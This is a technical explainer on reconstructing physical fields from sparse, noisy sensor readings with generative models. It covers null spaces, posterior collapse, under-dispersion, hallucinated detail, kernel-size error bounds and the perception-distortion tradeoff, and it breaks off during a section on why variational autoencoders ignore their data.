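# Posterior collapse and unsupported fine detail in generative models trained on sparse, noisy sensor data

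## What does it mean for measurements to support a detail?

In physics and engineering, a field is a quantity with a value at every point of some region, such as the temperature over a country or the speed of the air around a wing. Instruments record a field at only a few places, and always with some error. Reconstructing the whole field from those readings is an *inverse problem*. Scientists now often use generative models for this, which are neural networks that learn from many example fields and then produce new ones like them. *Physical-Field Reconstruction from Sparse Observations* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that applies all four main families of these models to physical fields. The results tend to be sharp and realistic, but some of the sharp detail comes from the readings and some from the example fields, and the reconstruction doesn't show which is which.

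Whether measurements support a detail matters once somebody acts on it. For example, a forecaster who sees a small storm cell in a reconstructed map needs to know whether any instrument detected it. A detail is *unsupported* if the readings do not determine it. *Posterior collapse* is a related training failure in which a network stops using readings that do carry information. Defining these ideas precisely requires four terms: forward model, null space, prior and posterior.

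### The forward model and its null space

The *forward model* is the known rule A that turns the true field x into readings y, where y = A(x) + noise. For weather stations, A picks out the temperature at each station and discards everything in between. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A splits the image into waves and keeps only some of them. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, treat both as the same problem of filling gaps, between stations in the weather case and among the waves in MRI.

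Because A discards information, different fields can produce the same readings. Suppose sensors sit along a line at positions 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, and the wave sin(πx/Δ) is added to the field, where x now stands for position along the line. The wave is zero at every sensor, so the noise-free readings stay the same whatever its amplitude. If the same wave is shifted by Δ/2, each sensor measures a peak or a trough. Whether the wave shows up in the readings therefore depends on how it lines up with the sensors, not only on how fine it is.

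The *null space* is the set of all patterns that can be added to a field without changing its noise-free readings. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe such patterns as "invisible" to the imaging system. They show that, for a linear forward model, any image splits in exactly one way into a part that the instrument measures and a part in the null space. A common check on a reconstruction, called *measurement consistency*, is to run the forward model on it and see whether the result agrees with the readings to within the noise. A reconstruction can pass this check while containing a false wave of any height, provided the wave lies in the null space.

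Support comes in degrees, because noise can obscure a pattern even when it lies outside the null space. If the wave is stretched by about 1%, to sin(0.99πx/Δ), and measured by six sensors at 0 to 5Δ, it no longer vanishes at every sensor, but its largest reading is only 16% of its amplitude. Suppose the amplitude has prior variance 1, nothing else about the field is unknown, and each sensor has noise of variance 0.25. The six readings together then reduce the variance of the amplitude only to 0.82. Bhadra and colleagues allow for this with a *generalized* null space, which also includes patterns that the instrument registers too weakly to be recovered stably.

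### Prior, posterior and a two-value example

Something has to fill the part of the field that the instrument missed, and that something is the *prior*: the distribution of fields that count as plausible before anyone looks at the readings. Bayes' rule combines it with the readings to give the *posterior*, the distribution of fields that remain plausible afterwards:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of the readings y if the field were x, and the forward model and the noise fully determine it. Adding a null-space pattern to x leaves the likelihood unchanged, so any information the posterior contains about that pattern comes through the prior.

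A field with two values, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show this. Each is a deviation from its mean and has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. One sensor reads x₁ with noise of variance 0.25, and no sensor reads x₂.

The variance of the reading y is the field variance plus the noise variance, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The best estimate of x₁ is y/1.25 = 0.8y, and the remaining variance is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.20. The reading helps estimate x₂ only through the correlation ρ between x₁ and x₂, so the best estimate of x₂ is 0.8ρy and the remaining variance is 1 − ρ²/1.25. That variance is 0.352 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.992 when ρ = 0.1.

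If the sensor reads 1.5, x₁ is about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If ρ = 0.9, x₂ is about 1.08, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so we have learned a good deal about x₂ even though the sensor didn't measure it. If ρ = 0.1, x₂ is about 0.12, with a standard deviation of 1.00, so a sample from its posterior is almost a draw from the prior.

In both cases x₂ lies in the null space of the sensor, and only the correlation differs. That correlation comes from the prior, so saying that the measurements support a detail is a claim about the measurements and the prior together, and it is only as reliable as the prior. Suppose a model learned ρ = 0.9 from its training fields while the real system has ρ = 0.1. The model will assign x₂ a variance of 0.352, but its average squared error will be 1.50, which is worse than ignoring the sensor and guessing zero.

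ρ is rarely known for real instruments, but one can change the prior and see which features remain. *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\* under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* (Feng, Bouman and Freeman, 2024) does this with the telescope data behind the first picture of a black hole. It uses four priors: two trained on physical simulations of black holes, one on everyday photographs and one on celebrity faces. The resulting images all fit the data but look very different. Yet a ring, brighter on one side, appears under every prior, including the two that by design contain no rings. When the true image can't be checked, this agreement across priors is about the best evidence that the measurements support a feature, and features that appear under only some priors lack it.

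### Reversion, collapse and under-dispersion

Suppose a model returns samples of x₂ that scatter around zero with a variance of about 1, whatever the sensor reads. If ρ = 0.1, the model is nearly right, because the measurements carry almost no information about x₂ and the posterior correctly reflects that. This is called *reversion to the prior*. If ρ = 0.9, the same output is a failure called *posterior collapse*, because the model didn't use a reading that could have cut the variance to 0.352. The samples of x₂ look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the reading could have contributed.

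*Under-dispersion* is a different fault, in which samples vary less than they would under the true posterior. When ρ = 0.1, a sampler might return values of x₂ that all fall within a few tenths of each other, as if the sensor had tightly constrained x₂. The table shows these cases and the wrong prior from above, using a returned variance of 0.01 as an arbitrary example of under-dispersion.

| Case | True ρ | Correct variance of x₂ | Variance the model returns | Share of its 95% intervals that contain the truth |
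|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion to the prior | 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 95% |
| Posterior collapse | 0.9 | 0.352 | 1 | 95% |
| Under-dispersion | 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.01 | 16% |
| Wrong prior (model assumes ρ = 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.352 | 66% |

The collapsed model passes the test in the last column because its intervals are wide enough, but its average squared error is 1 where 0.352 was achievable. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, make the general point that the prior itself is perfectly calibrated, so a training penalty for miscalibration cannot distinguish a good posterior from one that ignores the data.

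They also explain how a network gets stuck returning the prior. Their networks have two parts, one that condenses the data into a summary and one that turns the summary into a posterior. If a component of the summary is uninformative early in training, the second part learns to ignore it. The training signal that could make the component informative has to pass through the second part, so that signal falls to zero. The network then returns the prior for the affected quantities and improves on it slowly or never, even though the data could have determined them.

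Under-dispersion can arise even with a perfect prior, so it counts as a failure of sampling. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test whose true posterior they could write down exactly. It had 16 unknowns, 14 measurements, and a prior with two separate clusters along the two unmeasured directions. They drew 500 samples with each of several diffusion-based methods. Some methods missed the weaker cluster entirely, and others produced samples concentrated in a small part of a cluster. Most of the samples were individually plausible, so inspecting them one at a time would have revealed few faults.

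The literature uses "posterior collapse" to mean different things. In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) define it as equality of the posterior and the prior, and prove that it happens exactly when the likelihood does not depend on the hidden quantity. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a constant likelihood cancels and leaves the prior, so it holds even when inference is exact. Under that definition, a useless sensor and a badly trained network both count as collapse. This is awkward for field reconstruction, because one needs a better sensor and the other better training. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) uses the term for something close to the opposite, a posterior that concentrates on one cluster of the prior because the data single it out, which is how inference should work.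 Readers therefore have to check whether "collapse" means that the samples have become too much like the prior or too much like each other.

### Hallucination, and details that happen to be true

Medical imaging researchers had been calling false structures "hallucinations" for some time before Bhadra and colleagues related the term to the null space. They define a hallucination as a false structure that comes from the prior and could not be recovered stably from the measurements. This definition excludes ordinary errors such as blur, and errors caused by a wrong forward model.

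Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, divide hallucinations into two types. *Type I* hallucinations are visible artifacts, such as distorted or unstable structures, which a viewer can often spot in the reconstruction alone. *Type II* hallucinations are details that look reasonable but that the measurements don't support. For example, an extra eye in a face would be Type I, while glasses on someone who was not wearing any would be Type II.

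Their reader study suggests that Type II is hard to see without the true image. Three readers compared two reconstructions of each of 1,000 motion-blurred faces. A majority preferred one reconstruction in 6 cases when the true image was hidden and in 28 when it was shown. This evidence is indirect, because the study asked which of two methods was more faithful and did not count hallucinations, and most pairs were ties in both conditions.

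Jin and colleagues describe Type II in two ways, as detail that the measurement does not support and as detail that is inconsistent with the true image. These descriptions are not equivalent, because an unsupported detail can be true. Suppose the sign of x₂ is the direction in which a small eddy turns. With ρ = 0.9, a sample from the correct posterior has the right sign 72% of the time. With ρ = 0.1, it has the right sign 50% of the time, which is chance, so even when the reconstruction contains a true eddy, the measurements had practically nothing to do with it. Support is therefore better judged separately from truth, since it depends on the evidence rather than on what the world is like. An unsupported detail becomes a hallucination when it is false and someone presents it as observed.

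Two fields that differ only by the wave sin(πx/Δ) produce identical readings, so a method that gives one answer must return the same reconstruction for both, which will be wrong for at least one of them. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general version that also covers methods returning a set of answers. If all the answers agree with the measurements but the set is too narrow (under-dispersed), the method will add false small details, or hallucinations, to its reconstructions of some fields. The researchers also point out that the line between a valid reconstruction and a hallucination depends on the use, since a texture that is harmless in a picture for orientation may ruin a quantitative analysis.

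### One sample and many

A single posterior sample doesn't show which of its values the measurements constrain. In the two-value field with ρ = 0.1, one sample might be x₁ = 1.3, x₂ = −0.9, and a reader couldn't tell from those numbers that the sensor constrained x₁ and left x₂ almost free. Twenty samples would show the difference, because the values of x₁ would scatter by about 0.45 and those of x₂ by about 1.

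The same thing is visible in images. *Exact Posterior Score Estimation for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) shows four reconstructions of each degraded photograph side by side.

The four versions in that paper agree on whatever the observation fixed and differ in skin texture, hair and background. However, samples that look alike are not proof of certainty. *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?* (2026) reports that eight raw samples looked almost identical side by side because the real variation was small, and that it became visible only after each sample's difference from the average was amplified fourfold.

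Averaging many samples gives the posterior mean, which has the smallest expected squared error of any single answer. Daras and colleagues point out that it can be a blurry image unlike any real one. A single sample is sharper, but its expected squared error is twice that of the mean, because the sample and the truth vary independently around that mean. Its root-mean-square error is therefore larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Zhou and colleagues found a similar ratio when they reconstructed the source term of a Poisson equation with a diffusion model that took the readings as input. The average of 32 samples had an error of 8.9%, and a single sample 12.6%.

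Drawing many samples does not protect against a bad prior. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that in unobserved regions the samples vary only within what the model has learned, and may leave out valid anatomy missing from its training data.

### Four families of model, and two ways to use the measurements

A *variational autoencoder* trains an encoder, which compresses each field into a short random code, and a decoder, which turns codes back into fields. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a plain autoencoder usually decodes random codes into nonsense, and that a variational one avoids this by imposing a probability distribution on the codes. A *generative adversarial network* trains a generator, which turns random numbers into fields, against a discriminator, which scores whether a field is real or generated. The survey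 *Style Transfer* (2025) notes that the generator's distribution matches that of the data when the two networks reach equilibrium.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from corrupted examples. To generate a field, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually over many steps. *Flow matching* trains a network to predict velocities that carry a sample of noise to a realistic field. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) groups the two methods together because both learn to transport noise to data along a path of intermediate distributions.

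How the model uses the measurements matters at least as much as the model family. A *conditional* model takes measurements as input and learns the posterior directly from pairs of measurements and complete fields. The alternative is to train on complete fields alone, which gives a prior, and to use the measurements only during sampling, through *guidance*, a correction at each step that moves the sample towards them. *Gappy Reconstruction of Bubbly Flows by Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this second approach to fill in missing parts of the velocity field in a bubbly flow.

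Guidance has the advantage when the instruments change, because a guided prior can be used with a new forward model without retraining (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026, *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*). According to *GenSBI* (2026), a software package for this kind of inference, training a conditional model builds the prior into the network, and the posterior may be wrong without warning on unfamiliar readings. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches using matched networks and the same data. The conditional model generally gave more reliable uncertainty with less computation, but the guided one was less sensitive to a change in the sensor layout.

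The two approaches can also fail in different ways. A conditional network takes the readings as input and can collapse by learning to ignore them. A pretrained prior is trained without the readings, so problems start during sampling, when guidance has to approximate a quantity that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that popular approximations make the spread of the posterior too small or too large partway through sampling. The finished samples can then include whole clusters of the prior that the measurements rule out.

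## How much detail can any method recover from sparse measurements?

Better training or a better sampler can remove many reconstruction errors, but some errors come from the measurements and remain whatever method one uses. The simplest limit of this kind follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose two realistic fields, x and x′, lie a distance d apart and produce the same readings. Any single answer z has to serve for both fields, and

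d = ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖

At least one of the two errors on the right is therefore d/2 or more. The midpoint between x and x′ is exactly d/2 from each, so no stronger bound holds in general.

The wave sin(πx/Δ) is zero at every sensor, so the measurements don't depend on its amplitude. If the amplitude can be anything from −1 to 1, any method's estimate will be off by at least 1 for one of the two extremes. Leaving the wave out keeps the error to at most 1, which is the best any method can guarantee, although the result may look too smooth to be real.

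### Feasible sets and kernel size

Noise makes recovery harder, because two fields can produce the same reading even when their noise-free readings differ. The *feasible set* of a reading y contains every realistic field that could have produced y with some permitted noise. Iagaru and colleagues permit any noise vector shorter than a fixed length ε. The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between two of its members, and the *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter over all possible readings. ("Kernel" is another name for the null space.) No method can have a worst-case error below half the worst-case kernel size, by the d/2 argument applied to the reading whose feasible set has the largest diameter.

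The stretched wave from the previous section, sin(0.99πx/Δ), shows how noise limits recovery. At amplitude 1, its six readings form a vector of length 0.23. If ε = 0.1, waves of amplitude +a and −a can produce the same noisy readings whenever a is below about 0.43, so no method can guarantee a smaller amplitude error than that. Quieter sensors would lower this limit in proportion, but the limit for the unstretched wave would stay at 1 until someone moves or adds a sensor.

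The limit also depends on which fields count as realistic. Iagaru and colleagues demonstrated this by blurring the images in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and shrinking them from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels. No two digits in the collection have exactly the same shrunken version, so without noise the kernel size is zero. A network trained without noise produced no visible hallucinations on the first 100 test images, even though its training set contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. The same network trained with noise turned some digits into others, more often at the higher of two noise levels. The kernel size without noise is zero because the collection is treated as the complete set of realistic digits. A larger collection could well contain pairs that shrink to the same image.

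### When a method transfers a detail

High accuracy on one field can force an error on another. Suppose two weather maps differ only by a storm cell that barely affects the sensor readings. If a method accurately reconstructs the map with the storm cell from noisy readings, it will also return that map when there is no storm cell, because the readings are practically the same. *The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that methods that "overperform" on a single image can wrongly transfer details from it to another.

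A method that overperforms on both maps is unstable, because it has to add or remove the storm in response to a tiny change in the readings. For the stretched wave, the reconstructed amplitude would have to change by 1 when the readings change by 0.23, so noise in the worst direction would grow by a factor of 4.3. If the stretch were 0.1% instead of 1%, the factor would be 43. According to *The Troublesome Kernel*, hallucinations and instabilities are not rare events where they occur, and standard training may encourage them.

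Iagaru and colleagues turned this idea into a definition of hallucination that one can test. A method transfers the detail s, with size η, onto a true field x if the following hold:

- x + s is itself a realistic field.
- For every noise vector in some chosen group, all the method's answers lie within η of x + s, and at least one lies η or more from x.
- For at least one of those noise vectors, x + s is among the answers.

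Their main theorem assumes that the method's answers are realistic and consistent with the measurements. For η up to half the size of s, transfer then occurs exactly when the method is accurate on x + s, the field that contains the detail, meaning that its answers stay within η of x + s over the corresponding range of noise and include x + s itself at least once. The true field x doesn't appear in this condition, so one can check for transfer without knowing it.

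One of the digit experiments illustrates the theorem. A network trained without any 4s reconstructed a 4 as a 9. The researchers treated that 9 as the true image, shrank it and added a different sample of noise in each of 50 trials. The network recovered a recognisable 9 every time. It would have seemed excellent if tested only on 9s, but it got the 4 wrong because it recovered 9s so reliably.

The same assumptions limit transferred details in two ways. If the readings are within ε of what both x and x + s would produce, then s changes the noise-free readings by at most 2ε, so a consistent method can transfer only details that are nearly invisible to the sensors. Both x and x + s also belong to the feasible set, so the detail can't be larger than the diameter of that set, or than the worst-case kernel size. This second limit is hard to use in practice because algorithms that estimate the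 diameter from a finite set of examples approach it from below, so the estimate may be smaller than a real hallucination.

The theorem on small details from the previous section gives a more pessimistic result. It applies to a reading whose feasible set has diameter D, and to any η smaller than D/2. If all the method's answers stay within η of one realistic answer z, then the method transfers a false detail of size η onto some field in the feasible set. The answers stay this close if the method is very stable, so that noise hardly changes its output, or if it is consistent and returns a set of answers no wider than η. The feasible set is more than 2η across, so it can't fit inside a ball of radius η around z. Some feasible field x must therefore lie outside that ball, and if x is the truth, the difference z − x is a false detail.

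*Jittering*, which adds noise to the training inputs to make a network more stable, therefore doesn't prevent hallucinations. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that the feasible sets have to shrink, which means changing the sensors, the noise or the range of fields that count as realistic.

However, the theorem applies only to methods that return realistic answers, so it usually doesn't cover a method that returns a blurred compromise between two fields. At least one generative model, a diffusion model that sharpens Sentinel-2 satellite images from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels, seems to blur in this way. When the researchers tested it, its worst-case errors were close to half the estimated diameter, which suggests that it returned something near the middle of the feasible set instead of a sharp image. For brain MRI, they built pairs of scans that differed in the central ventricle, a fluid-filled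 cavity, but had similar measurements. Across 1,686 such cases, a standard network's errors were of the same order as half the diameter but rarely that low, and its answer typically matched neither scan.

### Methods that return a set of answers

The bounds above also apply to methods that return many answers. They measure the error from the truth to the *farthest* answer in the set, so adding answers cannot reduce it. A method that returned the whole feasible set would always include the truth, yet its error could be as large as D, while a single answer at the midpoint of two candidates has an error of D/2. The half-distance bound therefore concerns whether a user can rely on every answer in the set, not whether the set contains the truth.

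The theorem on small details doesn't apply if the answers are spread as widely as the feasible set, because they can't all lie within η of one z. This exception disappears when the user sees only part of the set. In the satellite experiments, the diffusion model returned 11 images for each input, and in one example the researchers had to discard four before the rest met the theorem's accuracy condition. As they point out, one could even keep a single image. The method would then transfer the full detail, although the model hadn't changed.

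### Why realistic answers cost accuracy

A posterior sample looks more realistic than the posterior mean but, as noted earlier, has twice its expected squared error. To derive that factor, let m be the posterior mean and x̂ an exact sample. Given the readings, x and x̂ are independent draws from the same distribution, so

E‖x − x̂‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x̂ − m‖² − 2E⟨x − m, x̂ − m⟩ = 2E‖x − m‖²

The last term in the middle expression is zero because the two deviations are independent and average to zero. The other two terms are equal. By the same argument, the squared error of an average of N samples is 1 + 1/N times that of the mean, so averaging ten samples gives a squared error 10% above the minimum.

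Exact posterior samples have more error than posterior means, but over many readings they have the same distribution as real fields, while the means vary too little. The table shows this for x₂, the unmeasured value in the previous section's two-value field, which has a true variance of 1. The third row shows the posterior mean multiplied by a constant that restores this variance.

| Estimate of x₂ | Variance of the estimates, ρ = 0.9 | Mean squared error, ρ = 0.9 | Variance of the estimates, ρ = 0.1 | Mean squared error, ρ = 0.1 |
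|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| Posterior sample | 1 | 0.704 | 1 | 1.984 |
| Rescaled mean | 1 | 0.390 | 1 | 1.821 |

When ρ = 0.1, the sample's error is about 2, compared with 1 for always guessing zero. Adding realistic detail increases the error more when the measurements support that detail less.

Realistic estimates can have less than twice the minimum error. When ρ = 0.9, the rescaled mean produces estimates with exactly the right distribution, and its error is only 11% above the minimum. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli studied this relationship between realism and error in 2018 and called it the *perception-distortion tradeoff*. "Distortion" is the average error, and "perception" is how closely the distribution of reconstructions matches that of real images. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the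 result. The lowest achievable distortion rises as perceptual quality improves, for any measure of distortion, and perfect quality lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by at most 3 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of squared error, and 3 decibels correspond to a factor of two. The limit is 3 decibels because posterior sampling always achieves perfect quality with twice the minimum squared error.

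Realism in this sense doesn't make an individual detail trustworthy. If the sensor reads 1.5 and ρ = 0.1, the posterior mean of x₂ is 0.12, and rescaling it gives 1.34. This large value comes with no indication of its uncertainty, and rescaling gives the same value every time for the same reading.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the reconstructions with the true posterior separately for each reading, a test that the rescaled mean fails. They also bound the *entropy power* of the error rather than the mean squared error. Entropy power is a measure of spread that, for a Gaussian, equals the geometric mean of the variances along its principal axes. The entropy power of the posterior is the problem's "inherent uncertainty", and no method's error can have a lower entropy power. They prove that any method with perfect perceptual quality has an error entropy power of at least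 twice the inherent uncertainty. An exact posterior sample reaches this bound in the Gaussian case, because its error is the difference between two independent draws from the posterior, which doubles every variance.

Between those extremes, the lower bound is the inherent uncertainty multiplied by a factor η(P), where P is the permitted divergence from the true posterior and d is now the number of values in the field:

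η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

For P = 1, this factor is 1.04 in one dimension, 1.75 in 100 dimensions and 1.97 in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is more severe for large images. But part of this increase comes from how they measure quality. The formula depends only on P/d, so holding P fixed as d grows requires a closer match for each value.

Entropy power and squared error can differ greatly when sensors are sparse. In the two-value field with ρ = 0.1, suppose the sensor on x₁ becomes perfect. The entropy power of the posterior falls to zero because one of its variances is zero. The bound of Cohen and colleagues then imposes no limit, even though x₂ still has a variance of 0.99. Entropy power is also unaffected by constant bias, so a reconstruction that is always 5 degrees too warm scores the same as one that is right on average. The factor of two in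 mean squared error is more useful for judging fine detail between sensors.

### From worst cases to averages

A worst-case theorem guarantees a large error for some field but doesn't establish how common that field is. Suppose the sensors can't detect a certain kind of storm, which is present on one day in 1,000, and that the maps with and without it are a distance d apart. The posterior mean stays close to the storm-free map. Its root-mean-square error is about 0.03d, far below the worst-case bound of d/2, but on the day of the storm its error is 0.999d. The map halfway between the two has the smallest possible worst-case error, but it would be wrong by d/2 every day, and hardly anyone would use it. A method can therefore have a low average error and still miss every storm. This matters most in areas such as medicine, where the rare detail is often the reason for the scan.

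In *Average Kernel Sizes*, Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025) derive a bound for the average case. For each reading, they collect many fields from its feasible set and compute the distances between all pairs. With squared error, the *average kernel size* K is the root mean square of these distances over all readings. They prove that every method, including one that returns a set, has a root-mean-square error of at least K/2 on the collected data, and that the best method's error is at most K. Computing K requires a way to generate feasible fields but doesn't require training a reconstruction method. The value of K depends on how the fields are sampled.

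If the collected fields are posterior samples, K² is the mean squared distance between two independent samples. An exact posterior sampler therefore has an error of K, the upper limit, and the posterior mean has an error of K/√2. No method has a lower error than K/√2 when each reading has many candidate fields, so the lower limit of K/2 is somewhat optimistic in that case. A method can reach K/2 when each reading has only two candidates, as in the original d/2 argument.

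The researchers' microscopy experiment is consistent with this. The task was to locate a single glowing molecule from 25 noisy images, with 1,501 candidate solutions for each. In the best of four microscope set-ups, K/2 was 1.86 nanometres and the average of the candidates had an error of 2.63 nanometres, a ratio of 1.41. In the worst, where the molecule was dim and the background bright, the figures were 8.23 and 11.6 nanometres, again a ratio of 1.41. Choosing the most probable candidate instead of averaging gave larger errors, of 3.61 and 16.9 nanometres respectively.

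### When measurements outweigh the prior

All these limits become small if few realistic fields fit the readings, and even a poor prior may then be good enough. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* tests how poor the prior can be. The researchers used diffusion models with 3 denoising steps instead of the usual 1,000, and some of the models were trained on a different kind of image from the one being reconstructed. They reconstructed each image by adjusting the model's initial noise until its output matched the measurements. They compared this with diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a popular guidance method, using a 1,000-step model trained on the same kind of image as the one being reconstructed.

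With 70% of the pixels removed at random from photographs of faces, a 3-step model trained on bedrooms reached a PSNR of 32.76 decibels, and DPS reached 31.98. This comparison favors the weak prior because the noise-adjusting method used with it searches for one answer that fits the data, whereas DPS aims to draw a posterior sample, and an exact sample scores 3 decibels lower than the posterior mean. DPS did better on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, scoring 0.14 to 0.17 lower. A fairer comparison uses the same method with a 3-step model trained on faces, which reached 33.78 decibels. The loss from training on bedrooms was therefore small, about 1 decibel or 26% more squared error, even though that training set contained no faces.

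The theory behind this result treats the prior as a mixture of M clusters and imposes two main conditions. No cluster may have more than C times the weight of another, and the cluster that best fits the data must beat the runner-up by a margin of at least δ₀ per measurement. With m measurements, the posterior probability of all the other clusters together is then at most

C · M · e^(−δ₀m)

Changing the prior alters C, but m is in the exponent, so many informative measurements outweigh the change. A 256 × 256 color photograph with 70% of its pixels missing still provides about 59,000 measurements, whereas shrinking the full photograph 16-fold in each direction leaves only 768.

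Both conditions limit what the theorem can establish about fine detail. If the prior gives no weight to the right cluster, C is infinite and no amount of data will help. The researchers checked the margin by comparing each masked photograph with all the others in its collection. The mean squared mismatch of the second-best match exceeded that of the best match by at least 0.09, with pixel values from −1 to 1. That gap is large enough to distinguish one photograph from another, but two versions of the same photograph that differ in one small feature would be much closer together. Even after the data have identified a cluster, the variance within it remains at its prior value along every null-space direction, so the kernel-size bounds still hold there.

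The arrangement of the missing pixels mattered more than their number. The table gives PSNR in decibels for photographs of churches.

| Missing part | DPS, trained on churches | 3-step model, trained on churches | 3-step model, trained on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of pixels, at random | 24.15 | 24.93 | 23.56 |
| Square, 9% of the area | 25.00 | 25.28 | 22.42 |
| Square, 16% | 22.28 | 22.31 | 19.20 |
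| Square, 25% | 19.38 | 19.09 | 16.81 |
| Square, 36% | 17.72 | 17.27 | 15.35 |

Training on faces instead of churches lowered reconstruction quality by 1.4 decibels when 70% of the pixels were missing at random, and by 2.9 decibels when the gap was a single square covering 9% of the image. In the largest square, the model trained on faces filled the gap with face-like shapes. Random masking leaves most missing pixels next to a measured one, while the square contains no measurements. A sparse sensor network is more like the square because it usually leaves gaps much wider than the details of interest.

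## Why do variational autoencoders learn to ignore their data?

Some detail is lost because the sensor data are too sparse or noisy, but a model can also fail to use information that the sensors provide. Most research on this failure, called posterior collapse, concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoder turns each field x into a random code z for the decoder. When one component of z collapses, the encoder gives it the same distribution for every field, and its value stops affecting the decoder's output. The decoder then cannot vary the corresponding pattern, so a reconstruction that relies on this decoder will miss the pattern even if the sensors recorded it clearly.

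### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to each training field. Calculating it requires an average over every possible code, which takes too much computation. VAE training therefore maximises a lower bound on it, called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder returns for x, and E averages over codes drawn from it. The prior over codes, p(z), is usually a standard Gaussian for each component. The reconstruction term, E[log p(x | z)], is high when the decoder can rebuild the field accurately from the codes. The other term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This term is highest when the encoder returns the prior for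 every field, so that the code carries no information about the field. It is included because people generate new fields by drawing codes from the prior, so the codes used in training have to resemble those draws.

For continuous data, a variational autoencoder usually models each value of the field as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The reconstruction term is then a constant minus the squared error divided by 2σ². A larger σ² gives reconstruction errors less weight relative to the divergence.

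### When a linear model switches a pattern off

The effect of σ² is easiest to see when the encoder and decoder are both linear. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues solved this case exactly in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019). Their solution uses principal components, which split the variation in the data into uncorrelated patterns, each with its own variance λ. If λ is larger than σ², the decoder reproduces the pattern with a weight w, where w² = λ − σ², so that the model's total variance w² + σ² matches the data's. If λ is no larger than σ², the decoder noise already accounts for all the variation in that pattern, so the best weight is zero and the code component collapses.

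Suppose λ = 4 and σ² = 1. Without the code, the mean squared error along this pattern is 4, which contributes −2 nats to the reconstruction term. With the code, the error falls to 1 and the contribution rises to −0.5. The average divergence is ½ ln(λ/σ²) = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the code improves the ELBO by 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81 nats. If σ² is 4 instead, the code carries no information. Just above the threshold, at λ = 1.1 and σ² = 1, the code improves the ELBO by only 0.002 nats.

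Fine detail tends to collapse first because it usually has less variance than coarse structure. For example, five patterns might have true variances that fall by a factor of four at each finer scale, with instrument noise adding 0.25 to each variance.

| Pattern | True variance | λ, including instrument noise | Nats carried if σ² = 0.25 | Nats carried if σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coarsest) | 16 | 16.25 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
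| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 (finest) | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.11 | 0 |

When σ² matches the instrument noise, the model keeps all five patterns. When σ² = 1, it loses the two finest, although half the recorded variance of pattern 4 is real. That loss comes entirely from setting σ² too high. Switching off a pattern is justified if it contains only noise. Such a pattern would have λ = 0.25, and at σ² = 0.25 the code would carry no information about it. If σ² were set too low, at 0.05, the code would use 0.80 nats to encode that noise. Determining whether a switch-off is justified therefore requires an independent estimate of the instrument noise, for example from repeated measurements.

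Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix σ² at 1. In the linear model, learning σ² along with the weights removes the problem, because lowering σ² raises the likelihood and lets the model encode the collapsed patterns. This remedy is less reliable in deep networks. They trained VAEs with 200 code components on handwritten digits (MNIST) and counted a component as collapsed if its divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images.

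| Initial σ² | Collapsed, σ² fixed | ELBO, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | ELBO, σ² learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −1,450 | 74% | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | −1,022 | 48% | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | −3,697 | 29% | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | −38,612 | 23% | −1,031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | −504,259 | 27% | −1,039 |

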